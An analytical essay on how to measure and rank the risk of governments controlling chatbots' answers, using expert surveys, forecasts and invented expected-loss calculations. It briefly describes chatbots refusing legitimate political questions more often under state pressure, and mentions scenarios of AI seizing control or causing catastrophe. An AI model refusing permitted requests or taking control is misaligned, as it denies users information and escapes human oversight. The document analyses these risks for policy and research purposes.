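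The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, reviews the research on general-purpose AI for governments. It divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts influence and manipulation under malicious use, and its chapters on systemic risks cover jobs and human autonomy. The invented case belongs partly in each group, and government censorship has no chapter of its own. The report makes no policy recommendations and sets no thresholds, so it is more useful for checking the evidence on persuasion than for ranking threats.

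### Harm without a single culprit

These differences reflect a theoretical disagreement about what causes large harms. In a 2019 essay for Lawfare, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that most discussion of AI risk focused on either misuse, in which someone does harm on purpose, or accidents, in which a system does something its makers didn't intend. Both categories concern mainly the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which arises when technology changes the incentives and institutions around people, so that harm can follow even if nobody behaves badly or makes a mistake.

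A practical test for structural risk is whether replacing one person would have prevented the harm. In the invented case, the answer depends on facts that outsiders may not know. If the prime minister planned every step, the harm is misuse, and removing him might stop it. But the regulator may have sincerely wanted fair elections, and the companies may have refused more requests because a fine would cost them far more than annoying a user. In that case, a new prime minister would inherit the same incentives and much the same chatbots, and the remedy would be to change the incentives, for example by making the rule precise or penalising needless refusals.

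In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive view, catastrophe comes from an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. On the accumulative view, many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived causes irreversible collapse. Her accumulative scenario combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic instability, and violations of rights.

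A toy calculation shows why the timing of a shock matters. Suppose a society starts with a resilience of 10, loses one point a year, and survives any shock smaller than its remaining resilience. A shock of size 6, such as a disputed election, does no lasting damage in year 3, when resilience is 7. In year 5, when resilience is 5, the same shock brings the society down. An assessor who looks only at the shock will blame it entirely, though the society would have survived it without the earlier losses.

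On the accumulative view, the slow narrowing of answers matters even if it never causes a disaster by itself. Its weakness is that almost any social problem lowers resilience a little, and nobody has a scale for measuring resilience. Societies also recover, and if courts, elections or new media outlets restore a point a year, the losses in the calculation never accumulate. Hungary in 2026 is evidence that recovery can happen after a long decline, so an assessor using this view should estimate the rates of both damage and repair.

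*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people as workers, audiences, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, people may lose influence over all of these systems, even if no AI rebels and nobody plans it. The systems also affect one another. A state that gets its revenue from automated companies has less reason to please voters, and it can use AI-made culture to make them accept the change.

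State control of chatbots' answers would count here as one step in that process, and would be most serious where the government also depends less on its citizens' work and taxes. It falls slightly short of the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear most, because the rulers, who are human, still benefit. Their argument assumes that AI will replace most human labour and that people will fail to protect themselves while they can. This reading deserves less weight from anyone who doubts either assumption. For those who accept both, there is reason to care about narrowed answers well before they change an election, and the possibility of lock-in makes that reason stronger.

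### In defence of narrow thresholds

Companies have good reasons to hesitate before adding "harm to democracy" to their frameworks. A company can test whether a model helps novices plan to make a known pathogen, another laboratory can repeat the test, and everyone can see whether the company added the safeguards it promised. Nobody has a comparable test for harm to democracy, so a company that promised to prevent it could declare success whatever happened. Such a promise may be worse than none if it reassures the public.

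Governments could also use a vague threshold to exert the control it was meant to prevent. If a company had to withdraw any model that endangered democracy, officials would argue over which answers did so. The FTC's proposal already raises this problem. A rule about pathogens gives a government much less opportunity to silence its critics.

These arguments justify narrow thresholds, but a narrow one is possible for information control too. Auditors can already measure the gap between a model's refusal rates on questions about one government and about others, and a company could promise to investigate and publish the reason whenever that gap widens by a set amount.

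Such a threshold should use a fixed point of comparison, because a slow change may never reach a threshold measured from the previous model. Suppose the refusal rate for requests about the government starts at 14% and rises by three percentage points with each of eight new models, while the rate for other governments stays the same. If the company investigates rises of five points or more but compares each model only with the one before, it never investigates, although the rate ends at 38%. If it compares every model with the first, it investigates at the second new model, when the rate has reached 20%.

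This test would show that information control can be measured, but it wouldn't measure how severe the harm is. Nobody knows how large a rise in refusals does as much harm as a given cyberattack, so a company couldn't use the test to decide how much to sacrifice to prevent information control.

### Choosing a framework

The choice of risk framework should start with the decision it will inform. A company that must decide this week whether to release a model needs a test with a clear result, which a theory of accumulating harm won't provide. A foundation planning ten years of grants needs a framework that counts slow political harm. If it borrows a company's thresholds because they are precise, it will exclude that harm before it compares any risks.

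| Decision | Framework to start from | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a model | The company's thresholds | The refusal gap, compared with a fixed early version |
| How to prepare for an election emergency | A national risk register | A scenario in which chatbots give controlled answers during a disputed count |
| Whether to pass a law or set purchasing terms for AI | HUDERIA | The combined effect with earlier rules, and how a hostile successor could use them |
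| Whether a country's institutions are weakening | V-Dem's scores and the structural view | Regular audits of chatbots in the country's languages |
| How to divide money among very different dangers | The accumulative view alongside estimates of sudden catastrophe | A separate measure of lost self-government, and an estimate of how fast institutions recover |

Before relying on a framework, an assessor should check whether it can count the government as a source of harm. If it can't, the framework may still be useful for assessing floods and foreign hackers, but its omission of state control is no evidence that the risk is low. The units also matter, because a framework that measures harm only in deaths or financial losses will give a near-zero score to a harm that causes neither.

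The period should be at least as long as the harm takes to develop. For the invented case that means six years or more, with the first year as the baseline.

It also matters who applies the framework and what they must do if the result is bad. HUDERIA covers the right subject but carries no penalty. The EU can fine a company but may have trouble fitting refusals into its definition of systemic risk. When the decision concerns a government's own conduct, at least one assessment should come from people that government can't dismiss or defund.

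## Ranking the threat against other harms

Surveys that rank AI risks put false information near the top and authoritarian control of populations not far below it. But they seldom list state control of AI-mediated information as a separate risk, so they are of limited use for judging it. They also differ in whether they measure how worried people are, how likely a harm is, or how bad it would be.

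### What worries researchers and the public

In 2023, a project called AI Impacts asked 1,345 researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, and 79% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations came next at 73%, tied with dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses.

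AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that 83% of respondents were concerned about false information and 77% about manipulation. Between 69% and 72% were as concerned about each of authoritarian control, dangerous groups and inequality, and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. Only 10% of the people invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented among the 1,580 whose answers it used.

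The item on authoritarian control covers cameras and automated policing as well as censored chatbots. A researcher who feared only censored chatbots could have chosen the item on control, the one on manipulation or the one on false information, so none of the three percentages measures that fear.

A scenario may also worry people because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that answers about concern can't separate these reasons. In the latest survey, the researchers gave a median chance of 10% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, yet fewer than half showed much concern about badly set goals. The 2023 median was 5%, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that four versions of the question got similar answers, so the wording probably doesn't explain the high figures.

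Results differ again when the question is open-ended. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how a University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. Someone can think extinction has a 10% chance and still mention a more familiar problem first.

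Median estimates don't show how widely researchers disagree. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that the middle 90% of researchers' answers in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. When Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, the middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written, including published surveys. Anyone who asks a chatbot to rank these threats may therefore get a consensus that doesn't exist among researchers.

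The public also worries about false information. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reports an American survey of eight concerns about AI. Fake photos and audio that could manipulate an election came first, with almost 40% of respondents "extremely concerned" about them. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compares the public with people who work on AI, also found inaccurate information among the most pressing concerns.

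These worries may be a response to the news. In early September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A few days later, a poll commissioned by Politico found that 63% of Americans saw a real risk of AI destroying humanity, according to *Politico*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, it is impossible to tell how much that week's headlines raised the figure.

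### Severity and probability

The most detailed expert ranking comes from MIT's *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks in three rounds, and showed them one another's answers between rounds. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

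Two of the 24 risks overlap with state control of AI answers. One, "disinformation & influence", combines disinformation campaigns, surveillance, censorship and propaganda, and 22.1% of the experts put it among their top three concerns. The other, power centralisation, covers companies as well as governments and was a top-three concern for 23.5%. Its average severity was 3.47 out of 5, just behind the three risks that tied for first at 3.49. The experts gave it an 18% chance of catastrophe by 2030, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, which is wide enough that its exact rank means little.

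Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a study like this may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The experts in the study gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with sensible precautions. The results are therefore better evidence of which risks these experts consider comparable than of how likely any catastrophe is.

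The ranking of harms in the MIT study depended on the question asked. Weapons and cyberattacks had the same average severity as competition between AI developers, but a higher chance of catastrophe (21.0% versus 16.6%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among top concerns but twentieth by severity.

The ranking of threats can depend on whether they are compared by probability, severity, or expected loss, which is probability multiplied by severity. As an invented example, suppose that over ten years a country faces a 90% chance of fake election videos that would cause the loss of 10,000 years of life, a 10% chance of a democratic collapse that would do harm equal to losing 5 million, and a 1% chance of a pandemic that would cause the loss of 7.5 million. The videos rank first by probability, the pandemic by severity, and the collapse by expected loss, at 500,000 years against 75,000 for the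 pandemic and 9,000 for the videos.

Forecasts of defined events are less vague. In May and June 2026, the panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated how many of the ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit would class as authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia are in that class now, and the median expert expected little change. If AI progressed rapidly, however, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight, which include the United States, Germany and India, would join them, and a 5% chance that at least three would.

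### A worked comparison

The inputs in this comparison are invented. A country of 50 million people has a 1% chance each year of a democratic collapse that lasts ten years. AI information control accounts for 20% of that risk, which means that one collapse in five would not happen without it. Let *w* be the harm of living for a year under the new regime, averaged over the whole population. It is 0 if people lose nothing, and 1 if the year is as bad as losing a year of life. The expected loss each year is

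50,000,000 × 10 × 0.01 × 0.20 × *w* = 1,000,000*w* life-years.

The same country has a 0.1% chance each year of an engineered pandemic that kills 250,000 people, each of whom would have lived another 30 years. The expected loss is

250,000 × 30 × 0.001 = 7,500 life-years.

The two losses are equal when *w* = 0.0075. Above that value information control ranks higher, and below it the pandemic does.

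A *w* of 0.0075 is equivalent to losing less than three days of life for each year under the regime, or 27 days over the full ten years. That average could mean that 1% of people lose half the value of every year, through prison, exile or ruin, while everyone else loses about a day a year. It also makes the whole collapse equivalent to 125,000 deaths. This would be consistent with the MIT scale, which puts an authoritarian takeover on the same level as mass casualties of up to a million. But Saeri and colleagues concede that their examples of democratic and physical harm may not be equivalent.

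The 1% annual risk is roughly in line with the forecasting survey. The panel gave a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. If each country had the same independent chance, that would mean about 12% per country over the period, or 0.9% a year. It would also mean a 6% chance of losing three or more, close to the panel's 5%. But the panel made its forecast for a world of rapid AI progress, and the eight countries may be much less alike than this calculation assumes.

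The table changes the inputs and keeps the pandemic at 7,500 life-years.

| Change | Expected loss per year | *w* at which the order flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000*w* | 0.0075 |
| Yearly chance of collapse 0.1% | 100,000*w* | 0.075 |
| Yearly chance of collapse 3% | 3,000,000*w* | 0.0025 |
| Share due to AI information control 2% | 100,000*w* | 0.075 |
| Share due to AI information control 50% | 2,500,000*w* | 0.003 |
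| Collapse lasts 3 years | 300,000*w* | 0.025 |
| Collapse lasts 40 years | 4,000,000*w* | 0.0019 |
| All three low values | 3,000*w* | 2.5 |
| All three high values | 30,000,000*w* | 0.00025 |

With all three low values, information control would rank higher only if *w* reached 2.5, which would mean that life under the regime was far worse than death. With all three high values, losing a little over two hours a year would be enough. The pandemic is also fairly mild by the standards of people who study engineered diseases. If it killed 5 million people instead of 250,000, the ranking in the first row would change at a *w* of 0.15.

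The share of democratic collapse due to AI information control is the hardest input to estimate, and it is easy to misuse. If a collapse needs both captured courts and controlled information, preventing either one would prevent it. Each cause then accounts for 100% of the collapse, so the shares can total more than 100%. An assessor who makes them total exactly 100% will underrate causes that work together.

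### Adding a small chance of permanence

Suppose that one collapse in 100 lasts 1,000 years instead of ten. The average duration becomes

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 19.9 years,

which nearly doubles the expected loss and lowers the value at which the order flips to about 0.0038. If the rare case lasts 10,000 years, the average is about 110 years and the order flips at about 0.0007. The result depends almost entirely on how far ahead one looks, and no evidence fixes that limit. Caplan's 5% can't fill the gap, because it is his guess about a totalitarian world government, not about one country.

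The pandemic estimate should also include the chance of a permanent loss. If the pandemic has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing the entire population, and the country would otherwise have kept a constant population for 1,000 years, the yearly loss rises by 5,000 life-years to 12,500. Against a collapse with a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years, the order then flips at about 0.0063, close to the original threshold. Dramatic rankings often come from counting a permanent loss on only one side of the comparison.

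The expected loss also depends on the discount rate. If each future year counts 1% less than the one before, perhaps because something else might end the regime, an endless dictatorship counts as only about 100 years. A 1% chance of permanence then raises the expected loss by about a tenth. Assessors' disagreements about permanence may therefore come from using different discount rates.

### What a year of democracy is worth

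The two ways to defend a value for *w* are to argue that democracy produces benefits such as wealth, health and peace, or that people have a claim to govern themselves whatever the results.

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson, is the best-known evidence on whether democracy makes countries richer. They compared countries that became democracies with similar countries that didn't, allowing for the slumps that often come before a transition, and found that democracy raised income per head by about 20% after 25 years. However, when Hristos Doucouliagos and Mehmet Ulubaşoğlu combined 84 studies in 2008, they found no direct effect on growth, only indirect benefits, for example through education and political stability.

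Suppose incomes are on average 5% lower during the ten-year collapse, and people value a year of life at three times their yearly income. The lost income would then add 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017 life-years per person per year, to *w*. That is more than twice the 0.0075 at which the ranking reverses, even if freedom itself is given no value. If the sceptical studies are right about growth, this part of *w* may be close to zero. Losing democracy may also not simply reverse the effect of gaining it.

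The economist Amartya Sen argued that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press, because newspapers report hunger and governments fear losing elections. In China's famine of 1959–61, officials reported false harvest figures and tens of millions of people died. The risk of famine could be the largest part of *w* for a poor country, but it adds almost nothing for a rich one, where famine is very unlikely under any government.

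Evidence on how democracy affects ordinary mortality is mixed. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2019 that adult life expectancy, excluding deaths from HIV, rose by an average of 3% in the ten years after countries became democratic. In 2006 the political scientist Michael Ross found little or no benefit for infant mortality once he included autocracies that earlier studies had left out for lack of data. In a country of 50 million, about 400,000 people might die each year. If a democratic collapse raised that number by 2%, and each extra death cost 15 years of life, *w* would rise by 0.0024.

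Democracies also hardly ever fight wars against each other, although they do fight non-democracies. A single large war could outweigh the effects on income and health, but nobody can say how much the collapse of democracy in one country raises the chance of such a war.

On the other view, a government that decides what its citizens may know wrongs them even if they are rich and healthy. Some philosophers would reject *w* altogether, because they think nobody should trade political rights against years of life. But a funder with one budget still has to choose, and that choice implies a value for *w* even if the funder refuses to state one.

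One way to estimate the value of democracy in itself is to ask people how much they would give up to live in one. Their answers are least reliable where the state controls information most effectively, because people who have never heard about a corruption case or a banned party may say they miss nothing. The survey would then produce the lowest *w* where censorship is most effective. It is fairer to ask people who have lived both with and without democracy. An assessor must also avoid double counting, since someone who says she would sacrifice a month a year for democracy may already be including its effect on her income.

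### Cyberattacks, loss of control and other harms

**Cyberattacks** are easier to see than state control of information, and governments usually want to stop them. Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025, about $60 per person, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. If the collapse of democracy cut incomes by 5% for ten years in a country with an average income of $80,000, each person would lose $40,000. If the yearly chance of collapse is 1% and AI information control accounts for 20% of that risk, its expected cost is $80 per person a year. The two harms are similar in size today, although much cybercrime goes unreported, and an attack that disabled a national power grid would do far more damage.

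**Loss of control over AI** could be much larger. The median expert on the same panel gave a 5% chance, if AI progresses rapidly, that AI will directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2050. That is about 0.2% a year. In the country of 50 million, multiplying that annual chance by 5 million deaths at 30 life-years each gives an expected loss of 300,000 life-years a year. Information control would rank higher only if *w* exceeded 0.3. For comparison, the Global Burden of Disease study, which weighs illnesses against death, gives blindness a weight of about 0.19. If AI progresses slowly, the chance of catastrophe by 2050 is 1%, and *w* would need to exceed only 0.06. These forecasts also include catastrophes in which people use AI as a weapon.

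Some people inside the AI companies give far higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times. On that estimate, extinction ranks far above information control, however much one values democracy. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a survey of national-security practitioners in which 40% saw at least a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe that killed 10 million people or more by 2050. None of these groups can check its estimates against a record of similar events, so the top of the ranking is its least certain part.

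**Job loss** may affect more people than a political crisis, and the MIT experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe even with sensible precautions. But governments can soften its effects with benefits, taxes and training, and voters can see it happening. Job loss is therefore easier to correct than information control, as long as elections still work.

**Private control of AI** is probably more likely than state control in most democracies but usually less severe, since a company can't jail its critics or ban its competitors. The two are hard to rank separately when a company's owner wants to please the government.

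**Disinformation from private groups** gets more attention in surveys than state control does. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 78% of 54 specialists considered election interference through deepfake videos an urgent risk. But an opponent can rebut a false video in public, and a court can punish the person who made it. Neither remedy works well against a government that controls the courts and keeps facts out of the answers AI gives people in private. State control should therefore rank higher for severity, though lower for probability in a healthy democracy.

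Information control can also worsen the response to all the other harms. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. A government that hid layoffs, cyberattacks or failed AI safety tests would likewise delay the response to them.

This effect is small if it occurs only after democracy collapses. In the worked example, the country spends 2% of its years under a regime that AI information control made possible (1% × 20% × 10 years). If the regime made the pandemic a fifth deadlier, the extra loss would be 7,500 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 30 life-years a year. Milder control, which doesn't require a collapse, could matter more because it may be far more common. If officials spent half of all years pressing AI companies to play down the dangers of AI, and this raised the risk of the AI catastrophe by a twentieth in those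 years, the extra loss would be 300,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 7,500 life-years a year, as much as the loss from the pandemic.

### Three positions on its rank

People who rank state control of AI-mediated information among the worst catastrophes can point to the number of people exposed. If the United States became authoritarian, about 340 million people would lose political rights at once, and other democracies would lose their most powerful ally. The damage might also be harder to repair than that of a pandemic, because citizens would lose the information they needed to organise and to see what had gone wrong. If one counts the distant future, even a small chance that the damage would be permanent makes the expected loss very large.

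This case depends heavily on how much of the harm is attributed to state control of AI-mediated information. The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists who expected more authoritarian countries cited surveillance and repression as well as censorship. Police, courts and cameras could produce most of the harm even if states controlled no chatbots.

The second position is that state control of AI answers slowly makes other dangers worse. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI systems can extend the reach of authoritarian practices, lower their cost and obscure who is accountable, though they don't originate these practices. On this view, a government that already pressures judges gets more from the same pressure when chatbots stop explaining court rulings. The position matches Fidesz's gradual capture of the Hungarian press, and it explains how modest changes in answers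 could matter without changing an election. But it is hard to test, since almost any bad outcome can seem to confirm it. A test would have to estimate how much controlled answers worsen a particular danger, such as how many days they add before the public learns of an outbreak.

Someone who considers the threat overstated can accept that losing democracy is terrible but still dispute the 20%. Few voters ask chatbots about elections, so at today's rate of use the answers could shift less than 1% of the vote. Fidesz lost with most of the media on its side. A government that wants to stay in power has easier and better-tested methods, such as changing the electoral rules or prosecuting its rivals. In countries where the government controls the press, foreign chatbots may help citizens enough that AI reduces the risk overall. If the share is 1% instead of 20%, information control outranks the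 pandemic only when *w* exceeds 0.15, which is not far below the weight for blindness.

All three can be right about different countries. In a democracy with a free press and several competing AI companies, a share of 1% or 2% is easier to defend than 20%, which ranks the threat below the pandemic unless *w* is fairly high. A share of 20% is reasonable in a country where the government already controls broadcasters and courts, and where most people get answers from two or three AI companies that depend on the government. A country's share could also rise within a few years if chatbot use grows faster than courts or parliaments can adapt.

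### Size and priority

The largest problem isn't always the best place for the next dollar. Priority also depends on tractability, meaning how much of the problem extra effort can solve, and on neglect, meaning how little others already do. Neglect matters because the first researchers on a problem usually find the easy improvements, and the thousandth has to look harder. For a given sum, the comparison is

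benefit = expected loss × share of the loss that the money would remove.

If *w* = 0.01, the invented country loses 10,000 life-years a year to AI information control and 300,000 to the AI catastrophe. Suppose that $10 million spent on audits and public records of government requests would remove 3% of the first loss, and that the same sum added to a field that already spends billions would remove 0.05% of the second. The first option would save 300 life-years a year and the second 150, so the money would go to the smaller problem, although the larger one is 30 times its size. If audits removed only 1% of the loss, the order would reverse.

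The evidence on tractability is thin. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask experts how easy each risk would be to reduce, but they did ask for a second set of estimates assuming sensible, affordable precautions. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about two fifths both for power centralisation, from 18% to 11%, and for weapons and cyberattacks, from 21% to 12%. The experts apparently thought the risk from concentrated power could be reduced. However, they may all have imagined different precautions, and power centralisation includes much besides information control.

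Specialists also disagree about remedies. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*, 30% of experts called government regulation the most effective measure and 15% called it the least effective. State control is harder to address through regulation, because the government that would have to pass the law may be the source of the problem. Measures such as audits from abroad, open-weight models, and company logs stored where the government can't access them are more promising, because they don't need its cooperation.

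State control of AI-mediated information is probably more neglected than the survey rankings suggest. False information tops those rankings and attracts funding, but a programme to detect deepfakes does nothing about a chatbot that won't discuss a minister. Governments spend heavily on cyberdefence and at least something on preparing for pandemics, but they have little reason to fund checks on their own influence over AI companies. Company safety frameworks mostly omit that influence too. A foundation could therefore reasonably spend a few million dollars on audits even if it ranked state control well below pandemics and loss of control over AI.

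Some of that work can't wait until the threat grows, because outsiders can't go back and test a model that its company has withdrawn.
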